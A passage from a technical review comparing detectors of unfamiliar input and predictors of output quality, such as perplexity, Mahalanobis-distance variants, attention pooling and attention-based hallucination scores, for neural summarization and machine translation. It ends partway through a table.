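Hofmann and colleagues say perplexity did well in translation because a source sentence largely fixes the words and grammar of its translation. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore low, and an unusually high perplexity points to a real problem. An article has many good summaries, so perplexity is high even on familiar text. This may well explain why perplexity did better in translation than in summarization in their tests. But it can't explain the conflict between the two studies, since the earlier model performed the same task on the same test sets.

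The difference more likely comes from the translation models. For summarization, both teams started from the same pre-trained model, and perplexity performed about equally badly on CNN/DailyMail in both studies. For translation, each team trained its own model from scratch. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps with the Adafactor optimizer, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps with AdamW and a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell.

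A model trained for twenty times as many steps may have become more confident about short, formulaic sentences such as those in software manuals. The optimizer or the way each team generated its translations could also matter. Measuring perplexity on the IT texts at intervals during one long training run would test the effect of training length directly, but neither team reports doing this. Until someone does, neither study gives a developer enough evidence to assume that perplexity will work or that it will fail.

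The fall in output MD on CNN/DailyMail probably has a different cause. Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to human-written reference summaries. Hofmann and colleagues' published algorithm computes output embeddings from the input texts alone, which implies that they fitted the Gaussian to model-generated summaries. Such a Gaussian already covers some of the model's usual faults, so a faulty summary of a CNN article would look less unusual. Hofmann and colleagues also used 100,000 training articles instead of 10,000, but a larger sample should improve the estimate of the Gaussian. Neither explanation has been tested.

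Output RMD hardly changed. If the later team used generated summaries for both Gaussians, RMD works without the contrast between human and machine writing in the original version. Using generated summaries for both would also stop good machine-written summaries from scoring as slightly unfamiliar.

Hofmann and colleagues write that in translation, perplexity beats every method based on output embeddings except their own, but this depends on the measure. They set each threshold so that 95% of in-domain texts pass and report the share of OOD texts that also pass, where lower is better. On this measure, perplexity averages 77%, compared with 81% for nearest neighbours and 84% for MD. But nearest neighbours have a higher average AUROC than perplexity, 0.744 against 0.723. The two measures can rank methods differently because the first uses a single lenient threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds.

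The claim also leaves out RMD, which Hofmann and colleagues test separately because it needs a background collection. Input RMD averages an AUROC of 0.792 over the eight translation sets, higher than perplexity's average. It does much better than perplexity on the Koran (0.962 against 0.718) and on the three news-related sets. Perplexity does better on IT, medical and legal texts, and the two are level on subtitles. The scores again mostly failed to detect the legal texts, with no AUROC above about 0.65.

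### What averaging can hide

All the embedding scores so far begin by averaging the token vectors, which can hide differences between texts. Hofmann and colleagues show this with artificial texts of two tokens, each a point in two dimensions. In a familiar text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an unfamiliar text, the tokens lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No token of the second text is close to any token of the first, but both texts have an average near (0, 0). Scores that use only the averages, including MD and RMD, therefore can't be used to tell the two texts apart.

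Their remedy, attention pooling, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It uses a vector *w* that it learns from the training data. With $h_i$ for the token vectors, token *i* gets the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta\, w^\top h_k)}$$

so tokens that point in the same direction as *w* count for more. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour them. The method computes the weighted average of the text and multiplies it by *w*. It does the same for all the tokens of the training texts together, and the squared difference between the two results is the warning score.

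With *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two artificial texts now get different scores.

| | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Plain average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weights | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Weighted average | (0.96, 0.96) | (0, 0) |
| Product with *w* | 1.93 | 0 |
| Squared difference from training value | 0 | 3.72 |

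The familiar text contains a token that matches *w*, and this token dominates the text's weighted average. The unfamiliar text has no such token, so its average stays at the origin.

A real system uses many such vectors, called heads, and adds up their squared differences. Training adjusts the heads so that familiar texts get low scores. Shrinking every *w* to zero would achieve this trivially, so the loss also penalizes short vectors. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight. If there are also as many heads as dimensions and the texts are equally long, the score has the same form as MD, so attention pooling generalizes MD.

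The table gives average results for input embeddings in the rebuilt experiments. Deep SVDD, one of the methods compared, trains a small network to map familiar texts into a tight cluster.

| Method | Summarization: AUROC | Summarization: OOD texts that pass | Translation: AUROC | Translation: OOD texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 60.6% | 0.710 | 80.3% |
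| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 27.8% | 0.697 | 83.1% |
| Attention pooling | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |

The improvement in summarization is large and comes mostly from CNN/DailyMail, where the AUROC rose from 0.690 with MD to 0.975. A further test suggests that the weighting caused the improvement. When Hofmann and colleagues set β to zero and left the rest of the method unchanged, the average AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.990 when β was 0.25.

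But the artificial texts exaggerate how much information averaging destroys in practice. Binary logits also start from plain averages, yet their AUROC on CNN/DailyMail was 0.995 in the same rebuilt experiment, so the averages of real articles contain enough information to separate CNN from BBC. MD doesn't use this information because it has no examples of other text to show which directions matter. Attention pooling nearly matches binary logits without training on such examples, though the researchers did use web pages from C4 to choose β and the number of heads.

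The choice of method matters less for summarization if a developer already has a background collection. When also trained on 10,000 web pages, attention pooling reached an average AUROC of 0.999 on input embeddings, compared with 0.997 for binary logits and 0.933 for RMD. RMD also needs at least 1,024 background examples for the summarizer, because the researchers could not invert its covariance matrix with fewer.

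In translation, attention pooling without background text still misses three quarters of the OOD sentences at the lenient threshold. A sentence has far fewer tokens than an article, so averaging may hide less. Background text helps more here, raising the average AUROC of attention pooling from 0.748 to 0.883, above binary logits at 0.847 and RMD at 0.792.

The learned weights do not show an editor which words are unfamiliar. Hofmann and colleagues examined them for four generated summaries and found it hard to trace a text's strangeness to one or a few tokens. The leave-one-out scores for sentences are easier to interpret.

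Attention pooling is slower than MD, but both are much faster than generating summaries. For a batch of 32 articles, MD took about 0.5 milliseconds, attention pooling took 6.6 milliseconds, and the encoder took 28 milliseconds, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds. A system that uses the input score to reject an unfamiliar article before generating a summary therefore avoids nearly all the computation.

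## Does unfamiliar text get worse summaries and translations?

A system that rejects unfamiliar articles before summarizing them saves computation but loses the summaries that would have been good. The loss is greater when the model handles such text well. The BBC summarizer of Ren and colleagues produced worse summaries as the text became less familiar. Its average human rating was 0.698 on BBC articles, 0.624 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.450 on Reddit stories and 0.376 on the SAMSum dialogues.

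The link between unfamiliar text and poor quality is weaker in translation. The average BLEURT score was 0.674 on held-out in-domain sentences, 0.588 on IT texts, 0.552 on subtitles and 0.491 on the Koran. But the model did better on the 2014 news (0.731) than on in-domain sentences, even though input RMD separated the two with an AUROC of 0.798. Part of the drop on the Koran may also come from the references. The English and French versions were presumably each translated from the Arabic, so a faithful translation of the English can differ a lot from the French reference.

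These are averages over whole collections. Ren and colleagues tested whether each score separates good outputs from bad ones by computing Kendall's tau between the score and the quality of individual outputs.

### Ranking summaries

The table gives tau with human ratings for 100 summaries from each collection, and for all 400 pooled. A positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction.

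| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | SAMSum | Average of the four | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.04 | 0.328 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.03 | 0.336 |
| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.15 | 0.384 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.19 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.15 | 0.300 |
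| Entailment (NLI) | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.25 | 0.381 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that perplexity becomes a worse guide to summary quality as text becomes less familiar, because its tau falls from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on SAMSum. On the pooled summaries, output RMD has a tau of 0.385, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. It also does slightly better than the entailment score, which needs a separate model.

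However, most of that pooled figure comes from differences between the collections. Among BBC summaries, tau is 0.015 for input RMD and 0.053 for output RMD, so neither helps distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Tau for input RMD is also close to zero on CNN articles and Reddit stories, yet it reaches 0.336 in the pool. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, and 60,000 of these compare summaries from different collections. RMD orders many of those pairs correctly because dialogues and Reddit stories are farther from BBC articles than CNN articles are, and they also get worse summaries.

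Output RMD also predicts summary quality somewhat within individual collections, with a tau of 0.314 on SAMSum and 0.214 on Reddit stories. This is probably because the output embedding depends on the summary, so output RMD can rise when the model produces one of its typical faulty summaries. Input distance doesn't depend on the summary, and its tau on SAMSum is only 0.133.

With only 100 summaries, a tau below roughly 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Most of the input values in the table are below that, as are perplexity's results on the Reddit stories and SAMSum. The drop in perplexity's tau from BBC to SAMSum is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, although the values fall steadily across the four collections. The entailment score's tau also falls, from 0.337 to 0.132, so the decline isn't limited to measures based on the model's own probabilities.

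Binary logits were among the best detectors of unfamiliar articles but weak predictors of summary quality, with a pooled tau of only 0.233 for inputs and 0.213 for outputs. CNN articles and Reddit stories get similar binary logit scores, though the CNN summaries are nearly as good as the BBC ones and the Reddit summaries are much worse. RMD scores for CNN articles fall between those for BBC articles and Reddit stories, so RMD predicts quality better.

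### How pooling creates a correlation

A small example shows the effect of pooling. Four familiar texts and four unfamiliar ones have these distances and qualities:

| | Distances | Qualities, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |
| Unfamiliar texts | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Count how often the closer text of a pair also has the better output. The familiar texts form six pairs, and the closer text is better in three of them and worse in the other three, so tau is 0. The same is true of the unfamiliar texts. But each of the 16 pairs that join a familiar text to an unfamiliar one has the better output on the closer side. Of all 28 pairs, 22 agree and 6 disagree, which gives

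$$\tau = \frac{22-6}{28} = \frac{16}{28} \approx 0.57$$

In this example, the distance only labels which of the two groups a text belongs to. Whether that is useful depends on what users submit. An app that summarizes whatever people paste into it will receive news, chat logs and forum posts, and using a score to hide the summaries of chat logs first will raise the average quality of the summaries it shows. The pooled tau is the relevant one for this app's developer. A newsroom that summarizes only its own articles needs a score that ranks summaries within one collection, and the pooled tau is a badly misleading measure of how well input RMD does that.

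The pooled tau also depends on the share of texts that are unfamiliar. If only one text in 20 were unfamiliar and the pattern stayed the same, fewer than a tenth of all pairs would contain one in-domain and one unfamiliar text, and the pooled tau would drop to about 0.10. Three quarters of the summaries that Ren and colleagues pooled came from unfamiliar collections. Few services would receive so much unfamiliar text, and distance will predict quality less well for those whose text is mostly in-domain.

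### Ranking translations

For translation, Ren and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from each of ten collections and measured quality with BLEURT. The table shows five of the collections, the average tau over all ten, and the pooled tau.

| Score | Held-out in-domain | Law | Koran | IT | Reddit comments | Average of ten | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | −0.081 | −0.171 | −0.147 | −0.093 | −0.117 | −0.09 | 0.007 |
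| Input RMD | 0.147 | 0.197 | −0.071 | −0.060 | 0.083 | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.30 | 0.286 |
| COMET (no reference) | 0.184 | 0.324 | 0.359 | 0.174 | 0.414 | 0.32 | 0.336 |

For translation, perplexity predicts quality better than distance does, both in every collection and in the pooled data. Perplexity becomes somewhat less informative on unfamiliar text, but its tau is still 0.222 on the Koran, and its tau on Reddit comments is higher than on in-domain sentences. The claim that perplexity fails on unfamiliar text therefore has much less support for translation than for summarization.

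Plain MD doesn't usefully predict translation quality in the pooled data, and in eight of the ten collections, sentences farther from the training mean had a slight tendency to get better translations. Sentence length may be the reason. A short sentence has few token vectors to average, so its embedding can land far from the mean by chance, and short sentences are often easy to translate. Subtracting the background distance would cancel much of this effect, which would explain why RMD does better.

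Pooling the collections raises RMD's tau but not perplexity's. Perplexity's pooled tau is 0.286, slightly below its average within collections, because perplexity is poor at comparing one collection with another. It tends to be lower on IT texts and subtitles than on in-domain sentences, even though the model translates the in-domain sentences better. RMD is better at comparing collections, which is the best argument for combining the two measures.

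### Combining distance with perplexity

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of combining the scores. The simpler one adds percentile ranks. If a text has rank $R(x)$ among *N* texts, its percentile rank is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = 100 \times \frac{R(x)}{N}$$

An article at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for RMD gets a warning score of 120, the sum of the two. Percentiles put both measures on the same scale, since a raw RMD may be in the hundreds and would dominate a sum of the raw values.

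The alternative is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and both RMD scores. Ren and colleagues fitted it on a random 10% of the mixed data, using ROUGE-1 to measure the quality of summaries and BLEURT for translations.

The table shows each score's pooled tau and the area under its quality-abstention curve. A larger area means the score removes bad outputs earlier. The percentile sum and the row for RMD alone both use output RMD for summaries and input RMD for translations.

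| Score | Summaries: tau | Summaries: area | Translations: tau | Translations: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.300 | 0.458 | 0.286 | 0.627 |
| RMD | 0.385 | 0.474 | 0.195 | 0.623 |
| Entailment or COMET | 0.381 | 0.469 | 0.336 | 0.644 |
| Percentile sum | 0.415 | 0.478 | 0.361 | 0.647 |
| Linear regression | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.645 |

The areas are useful only for comparing scores with one another. Withholding translations at random would give an area of about 0.636 over the full range of abstention rates, because that is the average BLEURT of all the translations. Perplexity has a lower area even though it is clearly better than chance, so the published areas probably cover only part of the range.

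Both combinations beat every score used alone, including those from the separate models, though the lead over COMET in translation is only 0.003 in area. A developer who can't run a separate estimator would gain from the combination. However, the comparison uses an early version of COMET, and quality estimation has improved since.

In translation, the gain from adding distance to perplexity comes entirely from comparisons between collections. Within collections, the percentile sum has an average tau of 0.30 across the ten, the same as perplexity alone. Adding distance lowers tau from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT texts, so a company that translates only software manuals would do better with perplexity alone.

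For summaries, by contrast, the percentile sum averages 0.25 within collections, the same as the entailment score and higher than perplexity's 0.15. The sum beats both of its parts only on CNN articles, where it has a tau of 0.350, compared with 0.186 for perplexity and 0.177 for output RMD. If this result holds in larger samples, perplexity and output distance catch different kinds of bad summary.

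The regression was trained on outputs from every unfamiliar collection, together with their quality scores. A developer may not have such data, because nobody knows beforehand what users will submit. But the percentile sum did about as well without any quality scores, so the regression's extra information mattered little. The percentile sum's drawback is that a deployed system would have to rank each new text within a stored sample, and the same article would get a different score if the sample contained more dialogues.

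In the abstention curves, the gains come from withholding summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, while nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries remain until the abstention rate reaches 30%. In translation, the system withholds the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and in-domain sentences and legal texts last. Input RMD alone beats perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. Users are unlikely to accept a system that withholds two out of three translations, so perplexity is the better choice at realistic rates.

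### Filtering translations by distance

Darrin and colleagues tested abstention more directly when they introduced RainProof. They set each detector's threshold to remove about 20% of in-domain text, applied the detector to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sentences, and measured the BLEU of the remaining translations. The unfamiliar sentences came from other domains in some tests and from closely related languages in others.

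| Filter | Other domains: unfamiliar text removed | Other domains: change in overall BLEU | Other languages: unfamiliar text removed | Other languages: change in overall BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MD | 62.7% | −0.7 | 60.1% | +5.2 |
| Likelihood | 24.2% | +4.7 | 64.6% | +9.6 |
| RainProof, uniform distribution | 40.9% | +1.9 | 83.2% | +11.5 |
| RainProof, in-domain examples | 63.1% | +0.1 | 57.0% | +5.5 |
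| COMET-QE | 17.1% | +0.6 | 24.8% | +1.5 |

MD removed about three fifths of the unfamiliar sentences in both tests, but this raised overall quality only when the language was unfamiliar. Without any filter, BLEU was 43.3 on the unfamiliar domains, close to the in-domain 46.9, so removing those sentences achieved little. On the unfamiliar languages it was 18.3, against 60.5 in-domain. MD added only 0.1 points within the in-domain group and 2.3 within the unfamiliar languages, so most of its overall gain of 5.2 came from leaving fewer unfamiliar-language sentences in the mixture, as in the example with eight texts.

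The likelihood filter gained 4.7 points under domain shift while removing 21.1% of all sentences, far fewer than MD's 36.5%. It also improved the average within both groups. But Darrin and colleagues had fine-tuned the translation model further on development data for this baseline, which may account for part of its lead. They also didn't test RMD, so MD's poor result can't be assumed to apply to it. In Ren and colleagues' translation data, MD's pooled tau was practically zero while RMD's was 0.195.

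Small differences in these results mean little. After likelihood filtering under domain shift, BLEU was 50.6 on in-domain text and 47.5 on unfamiliar text, but 50.9 overall. An average cannot be higher than both of its parts, so the overall figures must combine the test sets in some other way. MD's loss of 0.7 points is best read as no improvement.

The results also depend on how quality is measured. Using COMET-QE improved BLEU surprisingly little. On unfamiliar text, its correlation was only 0.21 with BLEU but 0.74 with COMET, a related metric. More probable translations of unfamiliar text were worse according to BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in an output and a reference, but not according to BLEU or COMET. Between in-domain and unfamiliar text, the correlation between likelihood and quality fell from 0.25 to −0.23 with BERTScore, from 0.28 to 0.06 with BLEU, and from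 0.44 to 0.23 with COMET.

### Training a predictor on encoder states

Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Needs Decoders?* that the encoder's vectors contain a good deal of information about quality, even though input distance gives weak results within collections. They fine-tuned T5 Large, a pre-trained encoder-decoder, to translate talks from English into German, and computed the BERTScore of each translation against its reference. Keeping the encoder fixed, they then trained a small three-layer network to rank source sentences by those scores.

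The trained predictor needs only the encoder's vectors, so it can predict a translation's quality before the translation is generated, as input distance is meant to do. One version averages the token vectors, and another learns to give some tokens more weight. The table gives Spearman correlations with BERTScore. Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, and its values are usually larger than those of tau. Confidence and entropy come from the model's own probabilities.

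| Test set | Confidence | Entropy | Predictor, plain average | Predictor, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks (in-domain) | 0.166 | 0.416 | 0.449 | 0.456 |
| News from 2019 | 0.329 | 0.393 | 0.376 | 0.392 |
| Medical text | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.455 | 0.452 |
| Average of six sets | 0.299 | 0.413 | 0.416 | 0.420 |

The predictor is about as accurate as entropy, which a system can compute only by decoding. Each of these correlations was computed within a single collection, so differences between collections can't have produced them. For typical data, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.29, whereas input RMD had an average tau of 0.07 within the ten translation collections of Ren and colleagues. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the models and quality measures differ.

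Distance evidently discards much of this information. Neither MD nor RMD accounts for which directions of the embedding are associated with bad translations. For example, if an encoder represents long, tangled sentences along a direction in which the training data varies widely, MD will give that direction little weight, while a trained predictor can weight it heavily.

Averaging is not the main problem in predicting translation quality. The predictor that uses plain averages reaches 0.416 and the one with learned weights only 0.420, so the average contains nearly everything that the weighted version can use. Learned weights did make a large difference for spotting unfamiliar articles.

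Fathullah and colleagues also predicted T5 Large's scores from the encoder of the much smaller T5 Small, and the average correlation was still 0.389. The smaller model's encoder is unlikely to contain information about gaps in the large model's knowledge, so these predictors probably learn, in large part, how hard a sentence is for translation models in general.

In a filtering test on unfamiliar text, withholding the translations that the predictor ranked lowest raised the average BERTScore, but withholding those with the highest entropy did not. The large version of the predictor took 17.9 seconds on a test set that T5 Large needed 827 seconds to translate with a thorough search. This is fast enough to make it practical to send easy sentences to a small model and hard ones to a large model before either has translated anything. The best predictor for this purpose learned the difference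 between the two models' BERTScores, because the larger model doesn't help with a sentence that both translate badly.

Unlike MD, which needs no quality scores, the predictor must be trained on translations with references. Developers of translation models usually have these references, and with them there is little reason to rely on distance alone to rank in-domain inputs.

Quality estimation can also compare a text with individual phrases and sentences in the training data, instead of only with the data's mean and covariance. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) describes a feature that measures the share of a source sentence's word sequences that occur in the training data. If a seven-word sentence has six two-word sequences and five of them are in the training data, its score is 5/6. Another feature compares the sentence with its nearest training sentences by edit distance. *Quality Estimation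 with k-nearest Neighbors and Automatic Evaluation for Model-specific Quality Estimation* (Dinh, Palzer and Niehues, 2024) also estimates quality from nearest neighbours in the translation model's own training data. Unlike a single Gaussian fitted to whole sentences, such methods can detect a familiar phrase in an otherwise unusual text.

### Predicting difficulty from the source alone

If much of the predictable variation in translation quality is general difficulty, predicting it may not require the translator's vectors or training data. Several recent models estimate difficulty from the source text alone. In a training example from *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025), human raters give two systems' translations of a sentence 76 and 98 points, and the model learns to predict the average, 87, from the source sentence.

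Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, compared such predictors on human ratings from the 2024 WMT contest, covering 11 language directions. For each system, they computed tau over the source texts it translated, then averaged over systems and languages. This matches selective generation, unlike the segment ranking of the 2025 contest, where the source-only Sentinel-src did badly.

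| Predictor | What it receives | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | source, translation | 0.221 |
| MetricX | source, translation | 0.207 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | source | 0.182 |
| Text length | source | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | source, target language | 0.080 |
| Word rarity | source | −0.040 |

Sentinel-src-24 performs almost as well as estimators that are given the finished translation. Text length alone reaches 0.121, partly because longer texts have more room for errors. Sentinel-src-24 also depends on length, and its scores correlate with it at −0.66.

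The result for word rarity is the most relevant to distance, because rare words are a crude sign of unfamiliar text. Rarity was almost unrelated to quality, and if anything, text with rarer words was translated slightly better. The contest's systems included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which were trained on so much text that few words may be rare enough to cause errors. This result doesn't test MD or RMD, which use the translator's own vectors.

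Text that is still hard to translate often consists of familiar words. Sentinel rated "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest WMT sentences. Every word in it is common, but a translator has to know that City is a football club and what a draw is. A plain sentence about developing hybrid vehicles in Europe was among the easiest. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects inputs that are hard for current models to translate, and the most frequent sources of difficulty include metaphors, cultural knowledge and words with several meanings. A sentence can involve any of these and still be close to the training data.

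Difficulty also differs between systems. Proietti and colleagues compared human ratings of different machine translation systems on the same texts, and tau between two systems was only 0.15 to 0.22. Noise in the ratings lowers these figures, but some of the disagreement must reflect each system's own strengths. A predictor that uses only the source text misses these differences because it gives every system the same forecast, but the translation system's own distance and probability scores could in principle capture them.

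Source-only predictors may also be less accurate than they appear. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) used about 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia, each with nine machine translations into French, four of them from encoder-decoder models. Two people had corrected the machine output to produce one final French version. The study measured quality with both COMET and the translation edit rate (TER), the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the final version, relative to its length.

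Sentinel's tau was between 0.30 and 0.46 for all nine translations when COMET was the measure, but its strength was only 0.05 to 0.16 with TER. For segment length, the same switch reduced the strength from about 0.3 to almost zero. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that Sentinel and COMET agree partly because both build on XLM-R and were probably trained on overlapping contest data. COMET may also have learned to give translations of long sentences lower scores regardless of their quality.

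The same suspicion applies to the encoder-state predictor. Fathullah and colleagues both trained and tested it on BERTScore, so it may have learned that metric's biases as well as real difficulty. The suspicion applies less strongly to the BLEURT results for perplexity and RMD. Neither score was trained on BLEURT, but features that BLEURT wrongly penalizes, such as an unusual style, could still be more common in text far from the training data.

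Marmonier and colleagues found that the most consistent predictor of TER was how low a probability NLLB-600M, a small translation model, assigned to its own translation of each sentence. Lower probabilities weakly predicted that more editing would be needed, with a tau of 0.14 to 0.16 between improbability and TER for most of the nine translations, including those by much larger models.

*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) compared source-only predictors with the translator's own probabilities on a related problem, predicting how much a sentence's translation can improve. Four language models generated 1,024 translations of each sentence, and the study measured how much quality improved when a system could choose among all of them instead of taking a single one. When the system chose the translation most similar to the others according to COMET, the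 gain for TowerPlus-2B, a specialized translation model, had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the token entropy of one quick translation, but only 0.25 with Sentinel's forecast.

That setup used COMET both to select the translations and to score them, which probably inflates the figures. When CometKiwi was used for selection instead, the correlations were 0.43 for entropy and 0.21 for Sentinel. Entropy also had the higher correlation for the other three models, so producing one quick translation first gives a better idea of where further work will help than examining the source alone.

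## Which detectors catch hallucinated translations?

Hallucinations are the worst translation errors, and they can occur on ordinary in-domain sentences. An input's distance from the training data can help detect only the hallucinations that unfamiliar text causes.

### What causes hallucinations

Unfamiliar text is one cause of hallucinated translations. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Their data and definition of hallucination, which roughly matches the detached type, came from earlier work on domain shift by Müller, Rios and Sennrich. Raters found hallucinations in 33–35% of the translations of unfamiliar text, but in only 1–2% of the translations of medical text.

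A system that withheld every translation with a high input distance would avoid most of these hallucinations. It would also withhold the other two thirds of the unfamiliar translations, but many of those were presumably poor too, since the average BLEU was about 10, compared with almost 60 in-domain.

Output distance might work less well for hallucinated translations. One model translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." That sentence could come from a medical leaflet, so its wording is typical of the training data. Output distance could detect it only if the decoder's vectors also reflected the unusual source text.

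Wang and Sennrich trace part of the problem to exposure bias: during training, the decoder always receives the correct preceding words from the reference, but in use it receives its own earlier words, which may be wrong. They had the model score correct translations of unfamiliar sentences and also random medical sentences of the same length. The model gave the correct translations clearly higher probability for only the first few words. After that, it gave both about the same probability, so a hallucination's average log-probability may look normal even if its first few words were improbable.

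Training the model by scoring whole translations sampled from it, which avoids exposure bias, reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26%. Widening the original model's search for a probable translation, from keeping one candidate at each step to keeping 50, raised the rate from 27% to 39%.

Memorization also causes hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models, each on a different random subset of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. They counted a pair as memorized if models trained on it reproduced its reference translation much better than models that were not. They then added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each source sentence. Of the 100 most memorized sentences, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences.

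These inputs differ from a training sentence by one word, so a nearest-neighbour score would probably treat them as familiar. Mahalanobis distance (MD) might do better because it measures how far an input is from the training mean. According to the theory that Raunak and colleagues build on, models benefit from memorizing rare kinds of examples, which may lie far from that mean.

Errors in the training data can also cause a model to hallucinate. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. In one version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. The model then translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a statement by a football player about a victory. That statement was probably one of the 21 English sentences. If so, the hallucination would match 1,000 training references, and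 its small distance from the training data would be misleading.

Such exact copying seems uncommon in a cleaner setting. In the benchmark from Guerreiro and colleagues' *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, only 4 of 44 distinct fully detached outputs exactly copied training references, although the outputs did contain long phrases that are frequent in the training data.

### A benchmark of natural hallucinations

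The benchmark contains 3,415 German–English translations. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a basic Transformer on two thirds of the news translation data from the 2018 WMT contest and held out the rest. Removing noisy pairs left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

Checking every translation by hand was impossible, so the researchers used ten existing scores to find suspicious ones. For each score, they generally took the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 at random from the worst 5,000. Professional translators then labelled these. They judged 60% correct and found 1,073 with lesser errors and 294 hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

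Average log-probability was the best detector that does not need a reference translation, and it did about as well as the version of COMET that uses one. COMET-QE was one of the worst. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations, and it missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that quality estimators were trained on too few very bad translations to rank them properly.

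Simple rules did poorly too. Counting repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another rule, from work on unfamiliar text, flags translations that share almost no character sequences with the reference, but it flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million.

The researchers included only translations that at least one of ten scores flagged as suspicious, which affects every result on this benchmark. The correct translations are probably harder to tell from hallucinations than typical correct translations are, so a detector may raise fewer false alarms in practice than it does here. The benchmark also lacks any hallucinations that only distance from the training data could catch, because distance was not one of the ten scores.

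Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair 200 translations that log-probability had flagged. They generated ten new versions of each with dropout and used COMET-QE to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third. COMET-QE worked well enough for choosing among versions, even though it is poor at detecting hallucinations.

Small random changes to the network were often enough to produce a correct translation, so the model was mostly capable of translating these source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most of the hallucinations to bad luck during generation, which input distance cannot measure.

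### Measuring how attention is spread

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs of hallucination in the translation model's attention weights. At each step, a Transformer's decoder assigns these weights to the source tokens. They add up to 1 and control how much information the decoder takes from each token. In a hallucination, most of the attention may go to a full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

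Their detector first averages the attention over all *m* output tokens. If $\Omega_{tj}$ is the attention that output token *t* pays to source token *j*, the share that source token *j* receives is

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Omega_{tj}$$

The first score, Wass-to-Unif, measures how far these shares are from uniform attention, where each of the *n* source tokens would receive 1/*n*:

$$\text{Wass-to-Unif} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

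Suppose four source tokens receive attention shares of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.95. Uniform attention would give each 0.25, so the differences are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.70. They add up to 1.40, and half of that, 0.70, is the amount of attention that would have to move from the last token to make the shares equal. The name refers to the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving its mass.

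Uniform attention is an arbitrary standard, because good translations do not attend to every token equally. The second score, Wass-to-Data, therefore compares the shares with those of good translations by the same model. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer runs the model on held-out sentences and stores the attention shares of the 250,000 translations that COMET rates highest.
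2. For a new translation, the system picks up to 1,000 stored examples whose translations are within 10% of its length.
3. It computes the Wasserstein distance to each of them, this time with a cost that grows with the number of positions the attention has to move.
4. The score is the average of the four smallest distances.

With this cost function, the distance between two sets of shares is the sum of the absolute differences between their running totals. The table compares two attention patterns with one good translation whose shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

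| Attention shares | Running totals | Wass-to-Unif | Distance to the good translation |
|---|---|---|---|
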